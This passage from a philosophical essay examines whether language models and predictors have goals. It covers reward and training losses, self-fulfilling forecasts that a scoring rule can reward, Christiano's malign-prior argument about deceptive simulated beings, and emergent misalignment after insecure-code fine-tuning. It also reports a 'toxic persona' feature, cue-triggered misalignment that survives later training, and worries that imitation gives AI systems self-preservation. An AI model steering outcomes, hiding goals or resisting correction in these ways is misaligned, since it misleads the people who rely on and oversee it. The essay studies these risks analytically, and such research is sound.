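where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that in a game the left-hand door pays 1 point and ends the round. The right-hand door pays nothing but leads to a room where the next action earns 10. With γ at 0.9, a learner that has already discovered the value of the room will raise its estimate for the right-hand door towards 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. It will then choose that door because of what the door leads to.

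Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and he holds that a system has goals only if the way it learned had this sensitivity. Base language models don't meet the condition, because during training the next input is text that someone already wrote, whatever probability the model gives to a word. When people use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of its input, but it never learned to choose words for their effect on that input. Butlin adds that looking ahead isn't enough. Some translation programs compare several complete sentences before choosing one, but they choose the most probable sentence, not the one with the best effect on their next input.

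His standard is stricter than the least demanding sense of "goal". It excludes a thermostat, which hasn't learned anything. It also excludes most programs that learn from reward which of several slot machines pays best, because their choices don't change the situation they face next.

Butlin's view is most questionable when it is applied to copies. Suppose engineers use reinforcement learning to train a robot to keep seedlings alive, then use supervised learning to train a second robot to reproduce everything the first one does. Butlin would say that the copy isn't an agent, because it didn't learn from the consequences of its actions. But the copy still acts to keep the seedlings alive, so, like the body run by spreadsheets, it has a goal in the least demanding sense.

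Butlin argues persuasively that prediction training can't teach a system to choose outputs for their effects. The argument doesn't rule out a predictor that copies outputs someone else chose for their effects. This gap is large because people write much of the text in a training set to persuade, sell, teach or win.

### What a training loss does

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a system doesn't necessarily end up pursuing whatever its training measured, even in reinforcement learning, where that assumption seems most natural. People often make the same assumption about language models when they say that a model "wants to predict the next word" because engineers trained it to do that.

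In one of his examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards the bin. The robot may eventually learn that the button exists and what it does. But training has strengthened decisions about rubbish, not decisions aimed at getting the button pressed, so the robot has no obvious reason to seize the button.

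Turner also answers the reply that training selects for systems that get high reward. If the robot gets a reward only when it reaches a certain place, and that place contains the only red object, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. The reward can't determine whether the robot has learned to pursue the place or red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that aim at it above all else.

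Turner later limited his claim to one family of training methods, which adjust a system's choices directly without teaching it a model of its environment. He also expects that intelligent systems may care about reward to some extent. Even within that family, a network could learn an internal procedure that seeks reward. His argument shows only that a system trained on reward need not have reward as its goal. AIXI differs because it is defined to maximise reward.

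Turner says a similar lesson applies to a training loss. A language model's loss is a number that software outside the network computes from the network's output. The software then changes each weight in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. The network doesn't need to represent the loss for its predictions to improve.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues made a related distinction in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Training may produce a network that searches through possibilities for those that score well by some standard it represents, which can differ from the standard used in training. For example, a network trained to predict grandmasters' chess games might learn to search for strong moves by scoring board positions, even though training scored the network on code length.

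This weakens both the slogan about wanting to predict the next word and the claim that predictors have no goals. If searching helps a network predict, training can produce one that searches. Whether that search amounts to a goal depends on how the rest of the network uses the result. The chess network could rely on the result when forecasting a grandmaster's move and give it less weight when forecasting a beginner's. The search would then work like a calculation about other people's aims.

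*Making the “stance” explicit*, an essay that applies Dennett's three stances to AI systems, reports that treating base models as having beliefs helps a great deal, while treating them as having goals helps little. Saying that a base model wants to minimise its prediction error adds nothing to saying that engineers designed it to predict text. The essay's claim rests on one person's experience of using the models, not on measurements, but it fits Dennett's test. Someone who knows what facts a model has picked up can anticipate its answers to thousands of differently worded questions. Assuming that the model also wants to be accurate helps no more than it did with the rain program.

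### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The case so far assumes that the data stay the same whatever the predictor outputs, but some forecasts affect the events they describe. The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, and according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) he illustrated it with a run on a bank.

Suppose that a widely trusted system publishes the chance of a run. If it announces 0.05, most customers stay calm and the chance is in fact 0.05. If it announces 0.99, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 0.99. Both forecasts are accurate, but their expected code lengths differ:

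- Announcing 0.05: 0.05 × 4.32 + 0.95 × 0.07 ≈ 0.29 bits.
- Announcing 0.99: 0.99 × 0.014 + 0.01 × 6.64 ≈ 0.08 bits.

Over 1,000 similar banks, the outcomes would take about 81 bits to encode with the alarming forecasts and about 286 with the reassuring ones. Minimizing code length favors no particular outcome only when the forecaster can't influence what happens. When it can, the most predictable outcome gives the shortest code, which here means ruining nearly every bank.

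In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs after it is announced. They show that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not a fixed point. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 0.2 plus half of whatever number the forecaster announces. The only accurate announcement is 0.4, which has an expected log loss of 0.97 bits. Announcing 0.18 makes the chance 0.29, so the forecast is 11 percentage points too low, but its expected loss is only 0.92 bits because the outcome is easier to predict.

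Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also finds that standard scoring rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating events, and constructs rules for yes-or-no questions that don't. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when a forecaster's influence on a yes-or-no question is limited, a suitable rule can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point. They prove that this is impossible in general with more than two outcomes.

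Forecasts influence events in practice. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* describes a 2014 projection that there might be 1.4 million cases of Ebola by early 2015 without further intervention. The projection helped to bring about the international response, and the actual number was far lower. The collection also quotes a proof that a pollster can always find a figure that will come true once published, though publishing some such figures would change who wins the election. In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, which inspired the collection, a company's forecasting system starts to shape the world in this way, although its makers asked only for accuracy.

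The Ebola forecast changed events without anyone training a system to change them. A forecaster like this, or a language model whose outputs re-enter its training data, would develop a tendency to steer events only if something favoured outputs *because* of their effects. Ordinary training on a fixed record doesn't do this. Suppose that, at the same point in each document, half the documents in a training set continue with a multiplication table and half with gossip. The table is much easier to predict, so a model that steered towards fewer later errors might give the table a probability of 0.9. But this wouldn't make more documents contain tables, so it would raise the average loss on that prediction from 1 bit to about 1.74 bits without reducing the loss on later text. Training therefore pushes the probability back to one half.

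Training on live outcomes doesn't always create the pressure either. If the bank forecaster starts at 0.05 and its designers regularly adjust its forecast towards the observed rate of bank runs, the forecast will stay near 0.05. The designers take the outcomes as given and never compare them with what a different announcement would have caused. A company does make that comparison if it runs several forecasters in different regions and keeps the one with the lowest total loss, or if it rewards a system for its eventual score and lets it try different announcements. Both procedures favour the forecaster that announces 0.99.

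Someone could reply that these procedures no longer produce a pure predictor, because they select outputs for their effects. That is correct by definition, but it makes the view harder to apply, because a developer can't establish that a system has no goals just by showing that it was scored only on accuracy. It also matters whether the system's outputs could change the score through their effects.

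To address this problem, Bengio and colleagues would train the Scientist AI on a fixed dataset and ask it hypothetical questions, such as how likely a bank run would be if nobody ever saw the answer. That question has a single right answer, so the system couldn't choose among self-fulfilling ones. But customers who see the answer learn only about a situation they aren't in. Also, a hypothetical that contradicts the training data may have a probability of zero, in which case any answer fits the rules of probability equally well. Bengio and colleagues suggest having a second copy of the system check whether publishing an answer would cause harm.

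### Agents among the hypotheses

Some of the programs in Solomonoff's mixture may contain agents. In a 2016 blog post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that this could make the mixture untrustworthy. A short program could simulate a universe with simple laws in which intelligent beings evolve. These beings might work out that predictors elsewhere use the mixture to make important decisions. They could arrange for their universe's output to match a predictor's data until a crucial moment, then produce whatever forecast suited them.

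Past data can't expose a deceptive program that has predicted well so far. Suppose an honest program for the rain record takes 60 bits. A deceptive one takes 70 bits, makes the same predictions for 5,000 days, and then predicts rain with certainty. The data can't distinguish the two before day 5,001, so the odds stay at 2^10, or 1,024 to 1, in favour of the honest program. In this example, the deceptive program has little influence because it is 10 bits longer.

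Christiano worries that a program that predicts a sensor's readings by simulating our universe might be longer than one that simulates beings with plans of their own. The first program must state the laws of physics and also specify which sensor, among everything that exists, produced the data. In the second, the beings can do some of that work themselves, by reasoning about which predictors matter. The program wouldn't have to state their plans, because the plans would arise from its simple laws.

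Bengio and colleagues reply that hidden goals make a theory longer and so reduce its weight. They add that planning uses computation that the system needs for accurate prediction. The argument about length counts against adding an agent to an otherwise goal-free theory, but not against agents that evolve in a universe that a simple theory describes. The argument about computation is stronger, since no practical predictor would have enough computation to simulate a universe on the chance that its inhabitants produce useful forecasts. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this threat needs more research.

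Other critics doubt that the manipulation could work even in the ideal case. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the beings would have to understand the mixture well enough to control it, with much less computing power than it takes to use the mixture. One response to that post is that algorithms for the same problem often differ enormously in efficiency, so such gaps are common. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* describes, and partly withdraws, the objection that "attack" is a misleading word for the result. According to this objection, if a mixture that weighs evidence correctly assigns significant probability to manipulative beings controlling its data, then anyone with the same evidence should do so too.

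Even if Christiano is right, the mixture itself has no goals. It weights programs by how short they are and how well they fit the data, and the goals belong to beings that some of the programs describe. But its forecasts would then serve those beings' purposes, so a system could have no goals and still produce outputs that are best explained by a goal.

### Adding tools and further training

A predictor can also become part of a system that has a goal. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could turn their Scientist AI into an agent with a simple program. The program would repeatedly ask the predictor what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carry out the answer, and include the result in the next query. The resulting agent resembles AIXI, with the predictor supplying expectations and the program supplying the goal. The same predictor will help to kill seedlings if the user changes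 the stated goal from saving them to clearing the flower bed.

The combined system has a goal in the least demanding sense, because it would look for another hose if its own split. The predictor inside it still has no goals, but that is little reassurance to someone whose garden the system is clearing.

The aim may come from the model's training data as well as from the user's request. A language model asked what an agent would do next bases its answer on human writing, in which people who pursue a goal usually also try to stay alive and keep their resources. Bengio and colleagues worry that a capable system could acquire human self-preservation by imitating people. They would rather train the Scientist AI from scratch to explain data than adapt a model that learned to imitate.

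Reinforcement learning changes the predictor itself. InstructGPT started as the base model GPT-3, which its developers trained further using human judgements of its replies. Each word that a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, and a judgement of the whole reply can reinforce an early word for what it made possible later. Butlin sets two conditions for a language model to choose words for the sake of later ones: its outputs must affect its inputs during training, and there must be a way to evaluate whole sequences. This kind of training appears to meet both. Deleting a sentence from the prompt would no longer be enough to remove the goal, because the training has changed the model's weights.

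Turner's argument still applies to a model trained on people's approval. Such a model might aim at approval, at being helpful, or at something else that happened to go with high ratings during training. We can't tell which from the reward, so finding out requires examining what the model does or how it works inside.

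## The view that the goals belong to the characters a model predicts

People usually write to get something done, so a model that compresses their text can save bits by inferring what each writer wants. Some researchers conclude that language models represent goals in some detail, but that these goals belong to the writers and characters whose words the models predict.

### A player who wants a draw

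Suppose a document opens with a chess player's remark on his own game, "A draw would win me the tournament, so I wanted a quiet afternoon," and then lists the moves. At ten points he can simplify the position, for instance by exchanging queens, or keep the game complicated. Players who want a draw simplify 80 per cent of the time at such points, and players who want to win do so 20 per cent of the time. One player in ten wants a draw, so players overall simplify 26 per cent of the time. This player simplifies at eight of the ten points.

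| What the model uses to predict his choices | Bits for the ten choices |
|---|---|
| The overall rate of 26% | 16.4 |
| His earlier choices | 10.5 |
| His earlier choices and the opening remark | 7.4 |
| Certain knowledge that he wants a draw | 7.2 |

A model that uses only his earlier choices starts with a probability of 0.1 that he wants a draw and updates it after each choice. In this example, the opening remark raises the starting probability to 0.9. Inferring his aim from both the remark and his choices saves nine bits compared with using the overall rate, so training that minimises code length favours a network that can make this inference.

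None of this shows that the model wants a draw. The document also contains the opponent's moves, and if the opponent needs a win, the model shortens the code for those moves by inferring that the opponent is trying to avoid a draw. If the player adds that he was exhausted after five hours, the model should expect him to blunder and lose. It would predict this loss as readily as a draw, even if it could find the move that saves the game.

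### Inferring the writer from the text

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) uses Bratman's framework of beliefs, desires and intentions to describe writers. A writer's beliefs and desires lead to an intention to communicate something, and the intention leads to a text. A language model has access only to the text. Andreas claims that language models sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the writer's states, and that these representations affect the model's output much as the states themselves affect what the writer says.

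Andreas illustrated both claims with an artificial encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, including propositions that contradicted each other. Each of the 10,000 articles had a single author and listed ten propositions that the author believed. Andreas trained a small network to predict the articles without information about their authors. A linear probe of the network's state partway through an article identified the author's type with 98 per cent accuracy. When he set the network's starting state to the average state for the first type, it produced that type's propositions 89 per cent of the time. The network had no consistent view of its own, since the articles it generated could contradict each other.

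Andreas found similar results in models of real text. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews. The activity of a single neuron predicted with 92 per cent accuracy whether a review was favourable, and holding that activity at an extreme value controlled whether the network wrote praise or complaints. In 2021, Li and colleagues changed a model's representation of a full beaker to that of an empty one, and the model then never generated an instruction to pour the beaker out. These edits show that the networks used the representations.

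The evidence about goals is thinner. Lin and colleagues asked models questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. The models answered about 38 per cent truthfully after an ordinary prompt, 58 per cent after a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and less than 20 per cent after a prompt full of conspiracy theories. The prompts contained no facts about the test questions, so the models evidently had some correct answers available and gave them more often when continuing a truthful writer's text. Because the experiment varied only the prompts, it can't show whether the models represented an aim or just a style of answering.

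Andreas suggests in a footnote that a system's beliefs carry a lot of information about what it has observed, whereas its desires are independent of its observations but carry a lot of information about what it does. By this criterion, the chess model's representation of the player's aim is a *belief* about someone else's desire, because it depends on the text the model has been given. A model that favoured draws regardless of its prompt would be much closer to having the desire itself.

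### Simulators and role play

In a 2022 essay, the pseudonymous writer janus called models of this kind simulators and the characters they produce simulacra. Janus compares a model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a bank robber's every movement, but the desire for money belongs to the robber, not to the laws. Similarly, one rule for continuing text can produce both a robber and a detective in the same scene. According to janus, a model trained only to predict can produce characters with any goals and any level of skill up to the model's own.

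Critics object that the word "simulator" suggests the model replays the process that produced the text, when predicting text can be harder than writing it. For example, a writer can multiply two large primes and print the product followed by the primes. To predict the primes from the product, a model would have to factor it, which the writer never did. A model's abilities therefore needn't match those of any of its characters. This is a good objection to the word, but it doesn't show that the model has a goal.

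Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, combine the ideas of simulators and role play. They compare a model to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, because the model doesn't settle on one part in advance. In their example, a user plays 20 questions with a model and asks it to think of an object. The model doesn't choose one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object.

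A person who plays the game properly commits to an object and has to answer accordingly, but the model's answers have to fit only the words already in the conversation. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a designer could easily fix this, for example by having the model record an object in a hidden monologue. A written plan could work the same way for an AI agent. Once the plan is in the context, it can guide the agent's later steps, as intentions guide a person's actions in Bratman's account.

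Shanahan and colleagues hold that a base model has no beliefs or goals of its own, and that a dialogue system built on one acts, but not on its own behalf. They still find it useful to attribute goals to the characters. Suppose a swindler prompts a model to sell overpriced cars by deceiving buyers. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. A model that plays the part well will mislead the first buyer about the age and the second about the mileage. An investigator who posed as each buyer in turn could detect the deception. Attributing a dishonest aim to the character lets us predict both lies, so the aim is a good candidate for one of Dennett's real patterns.

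### The Assistant as a character

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the view from base models to the finished products that most people use, including the Claude models made by their employer, Anthropic. They propose that a network learns to produce many characters when it learns to predict text, and that further training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They think it can be misleading to attribute goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, just as readers attribute goals to characters in a novel.

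Some of their evidence comes from odd remarks. Claude has written "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Researchers also started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about hiding its secret goal, and the model completed it by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues doubt that anything in Claude's training would have rewarded that goal, and think the network produced one that suits a fictional AI with a secret. Because the prompt already mentioned a secret goal, the answer is poor evidence that the system had any such goal beforehand.

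They are unsure how much of a product's behaviour the character explains, and describe several possibilities. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the network has alien goals of its own and the Assistant is a mask. On the "operating system" view, the network runs the characters and has no goals. Between these is the "router" view, on which the network has learned a simple rule for choosing characters. For instance, if developers trained a system to keep users engaged, it might switch characters whenever a user lost interest. Keeping users engaged would then be a goal of the whole system in the least demanding sense, even if no character had that goal.

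Marks and colleagues expect characters to explain much of a language model's behavior. Training tends to adapt mechanisms a network already has, and prediction has already given it ways to produce characters that pursue goals. But they note that reinforcement learning has created strong chess and Go programs from random starting weights, with no characters to draw on. They therefore think much more of this training could make language models depend less on characters.

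### Bad code and bad characters

Training can change a character, as an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025) shows. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code, and it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes the training data as 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that contained a security flaw. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), puts the rate of broadly harmful behaviour at about 20 per cent for GPT-4o and about 50 per cent for the later GPT-4.1.

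Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of person would give such answers. Someone who slips security holes into a beginner's program is more likely than most people to wish others harm, so training on the code makes a malicious Assistant more probable. A variation on the experiment supports this. When the training requests explicitly ask for insecure code, the same answers imply something different about the person who wrote them, and training on them no longer makes the model broadly misaligned.

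The explanation is less convincing as a literal account of updating on evidence. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a malicious programmer, and such a programmer is 50 times as likely as an honest one to leave a security hole without being asked. Two examples would make malice more likely than honesty, and 6,000 would make it practically certain, yet GPT-4o's rate was only about 20 per cent. The evidence might also favour a careless programmer, or one who is malicious only about code. Marks and colleagues themselves think treating training as pure updating is too strong.

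Wang and colleagues got the same effect from bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on the bad car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. They also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, rewarding the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers. In its written reasoning, the trained model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona". Rewards for wrong answers give a model little information about how to behave elsewhere, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on a representation the model already had. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), Soligo and colleagues later argued that models learn general misalignment more easily than the narrow kind. In terms of compression, a network that already represents villains may need only a small change to become malicious in general,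 and a larger one to become malicious only about cars.

Several groups have looked for that representation. Wang and colleagues broke GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, compared them before and after the harmful training, and found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Increasing the most effective one, which they call the toxic persona feature, made the original model misaligned, and reducing it suppressed misalignment in the trained versions. Marks and colleagues add that the feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Soligo and colleagues found a single direction in the activity of Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model. The survey reports that adding this direction to the ordinary model misaligned up to 50 per cent of its answers, and that removing it from the misaligned version eliminated the effect.

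Control over a broad trait isn't always so complete. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 per cent. Steering its activations towards honesty lowered the rate to 24.2 per cent with one method and 20.8 per cent with another.

These experiments are good evidence that training on a narrow task can change a general trait, and that the trait has an identifiable basis inside the network. They are weaker evidence about goals, because bad behavior in different situations needn't aim at a common outcome. For example, someone might recommend a bank robbery in one conversation and give dangerous medical advice in another without pursuing the same end in both.

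### A character with tools

Suppose a nursery puts an AI assistant in charge of its greenhouse, with access to email, a bank account and the taps. In the least demanding sense, the whole system has the goal of keeping the seedlings alive, as with the predictor that a simple program turns into an agent. One could still describe the system as a network playing a gardener, but Shanahan and colleagues accept that once role play affects the world through tools, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot".

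The word "playing" has a clear sense for human actors because they have goals of their own. An actor who stabs a colleague on stage takes care not to hurt him and goes home after the performance, which makes sense only if she has aims that the character lacks. Shanahan and colleagues deny that a base model has any such aims behind its roles. If they are right, there is no actor with separate aims behind the character, and describing the greenhouse system as "only" playing a gardener does very little to help us predict what it will do.

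A pure predictor playing a gardener still differs from a system that has the gardener's goal. The predictor does what such a gardener would probably do, and real gardeners sometimes forget to water in a heatwave. In a tragedy, the seedlings might die because that fits the story. A system with the goal of keeping them alive should use whatever ability it has to do so, even where the character would fail. Reinforcement learning on completed tasks weakens this difference, because it rewards watering the plants rather than portraying a forgetful gardener accurately. Shanahan and colleagues left open whether their distinction between the model and its characters would survive such training.

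### Whether the character lasts

A defender of the view can reply that the characters are too unstable to be agents, since an agent doesn't lose its goals when someone changes the punctuation of a question. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, and it continued the text as part of a programming file. They also cite an experiment in which a request to repeat a word many times eventually made an assistant produce text resembling its training data. Lu and colleagues found that emotional conversations could move models away from their usual Assistant-like behaviour.

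The counter-reply is that further training makes one character much more stable. Lu and colleagues identified a direction in models' internal activity that corresponds to being an AI assistant. This direction also exists in base models, where it appears to represent helpful human professionals. Trained models lie near one end of it by default. Some of the Assistant's traits also appear in text that the Assistant isn't speaking. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no user or Assistant in the text, the model always changed the subject.

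Their coin-flip experiment is more informative. A user describes two tasks, one of which the Assistant strongly prefers, and says a coin flip will decide between them. The network then predicts the *user's* next word. In one case, heads meant a probability puzzle and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. If the coin is fair, this forecast has an average log loss of about 3.4 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even forecast. The base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability, but the trained model favoured the outcome the Assistant prefers across many versions of the test.

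Dumas, in a short forum post, reads this as the Assistant steering the text towards what it prefers, even when someone else is speaking. Marks and colleagues also consider that the Assistant's traits may simply leak into everything the network writes. On either reading, the trained network's predictions are worse than its base model's and skewed towards the Assistant's preferences, so treating it as a neutral simulator would lead to wrong predictions about what it writes. By Andreas's criterion, a preference that persists across so many contexts is closer to a desire than the chess model's inference about a player. The preference is also harder to attribute only to a character, since it affects lines that the character doesn't speak.

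This stability can be limited. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless training examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. *Knowingly Wrong* also describes work by Dubiński and colleagues on models that are misaligned only when certain cues are present. After later harmless training, general tests no longer detected the misalignment, but it still appeared on prompts that resembled the original training. A developer who saw the same friendly Assistant in a thousand ordinary conversations could therefore be wrong about which character would appear in the greenhouse.

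## When a goal explains behaviour better than a mechanism does

By Dennett's criterion, a system has a goal if attributing the goal to it makes its behaviour easier to predict. To find out whether the goal also explains the behaviour better than a mechanism does, we have to compare the lengths of the two descriptions in bits.

### Regularity without a goal

In *Apparent actions and apparent goal-directedness*, Biehl and Polani (2015) asked which sequences of observations would look like the work of an agent to a passive observer. They defined a sequence's apparent goal-directedness as its compressibility, because any direction in behaviour leaves a pattern and any pattern makes the sequence more compressible. The measure is l(S) − Z(S), where l(S) is the length of the recorded sequence and Z(S) is its length after compression with a program such as gzip.

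A thrown ball scores highly because the equations of motion compress its path. Biehl and Polani therefore also require apparent actions. An apparent action occurs when the observer sees the same thing twice, with the same memories both times, and different things follow. The ball shows none, because an observer who remembers its previous position can work out where it will go. A speck of dust jostled by water molecules shows many apparent actions, but its path hardly compresses. A thief guessing the combination of a safe meets both requirements, since every guess starts from the same position and he never tries a combination twice.

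The rain record also meets both requirements. Rain follows some dry days and not others, and an observer who remembers only the day before can't tell which. An ideal compressor saves 531 of the record's 1,000 bits. The thief's guesses compress much less. If the safe has 1,000 combinations, a list of 100 guesses takes about 997 bits, and knowing that he never repeats a guess saves only about 7 of them. By this measure, the weather is far more goal-directed than the thief, even though he is obviously trying to open the safe.

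Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, also work only from observable behaviour, but they use five measures and treat none of them as sufficient. The first is the uncertainty about the next action given the surroundings, which is close to Biehl and Polani's apparent action. Someone who chooses by throwing a die would score highly on it, so the second is how much a system's past actions reveal about its next one. The third adds up the cases in which the surroundings made an action less likely and the system did it anyway. For example, if people on a street normally walk on 90 per cent of the time, but only 30 per cent of the time when they see money, someone who walks past a 20-dollar note on her way to work scores log2(0.9/0.3), or about 1.6 bits. The last two are how loosely actions depend on single events and the complexity of the patterns they respond to.

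This criterion is harder to satisfy than compressibility, but it excludes the action's purpose by design. Rain when the barometer is high is also unlikely, and would be assigned bits in the same way as the woman who ignores the money. None of these measures compares an explanation that mentions a goal with one that doesn't.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) make that comparison in *Agents and Devices* by describing the same system as a device and as an agent. A device is a rule that turns the history of inputs and outputs into probabilities for the next output. An agent is a utility function, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action according to that function.

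The observer doesn't know which device or which utility function to use, so Orseau and colleagues average over all of them, much as Solomonoff's mixture averages over programs. If w stands for the weight of each candidate, the two mixtures give the observed actions the probabilities

M_d = Σ w_d · P(actions | device d) and M_g = Σ w_u · P(actions | utility function u).

They assume in advance that the system is equally likely to be an agent or a device. Bayes' rule then gives

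P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_d + M_g).

The negative logarithm of each mixture's probability is a code length, so the more probable description is also shorter. Orseau and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give lengths in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

They tried this on an object that moves up, down, left or right in a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices could respond only to the last move and the contents of the cell ahead, which makes 24 situations and about 280 trillion fixed rules. In each situation, the device mixture learns by Laplace's rule. It gives the first move a probability of 1/4, then gives repetitions of that move 2/5, 3/6 and so on. An object that went round a small square for 24 steps would meet four situations six times each, and recording its moves with this mixture would take about 17.7 nats.

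The possible goals were the four balloons, with equal weights. For each balloon, Orseau and colleagues worked out the shortest routes and averaged over every possible proportion of wrong moves, from none to all. Suppose an object makes 20 moves, each the only best move towards its balloon. Naming the balloon takes ln 4 nats and recording the moves takes ln 21 nats, for a total of about 4.4. The total grows very slowly as the route gets longer, although each choice between two equally good moves adds 0.69 nats.

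The table gives the code lengths they reported, in nats. The odds follow from the difference between the two lengths.

| What the object did | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
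| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| Changed target on the way | 64.49 | 30.30 | 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

For the object that went straight to a balloon, the agent description is 6.85 nats shorter. If the two descriptions start out equally probable, the odds that the object is an agent are about 940 to 1 (e^6.85). If only one object in 1,000 in such grids were an agent, the same evidence would leave the odds about even.

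The object that turned at walls follows a simple rule, and Orseau and colleagues think that stating this rule removes any temptation to say the object wants to avoid walls. But none of the four goals on their list had anything to do with walls. If the list had included staying close to a wall, the agent description might have been nearly as short as the device description. The result shows that a reflex explains this behaviour better than wanting a balloon does, but it doesn't rule out other goals. The paper's printed posterior for this run also implies a gap of 17.24 nats, while its code lengths give 25.46.

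Whether an observer takes an object for an agent or a device can depend heavily on the kinds of agent the observer considers. In one run, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal in this run, and the agent description took 30.30 nats. Without that allowance it took 92.14 nats, about 28 more than the device description, so an observer who assumed that agents never change goals would have been almost certain that the object was a device.

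Neither description compressed the moves of the object that moved at random. Listing its 100 moves with no model takes 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats, which is less than either mixture takes. By Dennett's test, neither description captured a real pattern, and the odds of 12 to 1 mean only that the device description was the less bad of the two.

### Thermostats and Go players

Orseau and colleagues also discuss three of Dennett's examples less formally, outside the grid. Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but they would then have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly.

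A thermostat is the borderline case because describing its mechanism ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") takes about as many words as describing its goal ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). If one description took 40 bits in some language and the other 38, the odds would favour the shorter one by only 4 to 1, and a slightly different language could reverse them.

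The policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a much clearer case. It takes a board position and outputs a move without searching ahead, so it is as purely reactive as the thermostat. But describing its mechanism would mostly mean listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

Describing a player by its goal leaves more to record, since a player who wants to win can often choose among several good moves. Suppose the player's weights take 100 million bits to state and predict every move exactly, while an observer who knows only the goal needs another 2 bits for each move. The goal description is shorter for the first 50 million moves, which is more than anyone is likely to watch. But 2 bits a move is enough only if the observer can already tell good moves from bad ones, so she must be a strong player or have a strong program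 to help her.

### Who pays for the planning

That Go skill ought to appear somewhere in the accounts. In the grid world, the agent description included the shortest routes at no charge. If devices can be any computer program, though, one of the programs is an interpreter, which reads a utility function and calculates the best actions for it. A device description can consist of this interpreter followed by the goal. If the interpreter is c bits long, then

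shortest device description ≤ shortest agent description + c.

If the interpreter is 2,000 bits long, some device description of the Go player makes the same predictions as the goal description and is at most 2,000 bits longer. The 100 million bits of weights are therefore one description of the mechanism, but not the shortest. The 2,000-bit limit holds however many games the observer watches, so evidence can never favour the goal description by more than c bits.

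Talk of mechanisms can't always replace talk of goals, because the mechanism in this argument works by reading a goal and planning to reach it. An observer who found that this was the shortest device description would have good reason to say that the system has the goal.

Conversely, a utility function can contain a copy of a device's rule and reward the system for obeying it, so any reflex can be described as a goal by adding a fixed length to the description. If neither kind of description is restricted, the two lengths can therefore differ only by limited amounts that depend on the language. The large differences in the grid world came partly from allowing only simple reflexes as devices and only four balloons as goals. Such restrictions are reasonable when an observer knows something about the system, but they are part of the evidence and she should state them.

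Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising slow programs. An interpreter that found good Go moves by searching every line of play would be short but hopelessly slow, so the penalty would count heavily against it and make the limit much weaker. But agents' planning would still go unpenalised, so almost everything might look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on goals, so that a utility function of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. They offer this only as an example and give no argument for a factor of two in particular.

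### Degrees of goal-directedness

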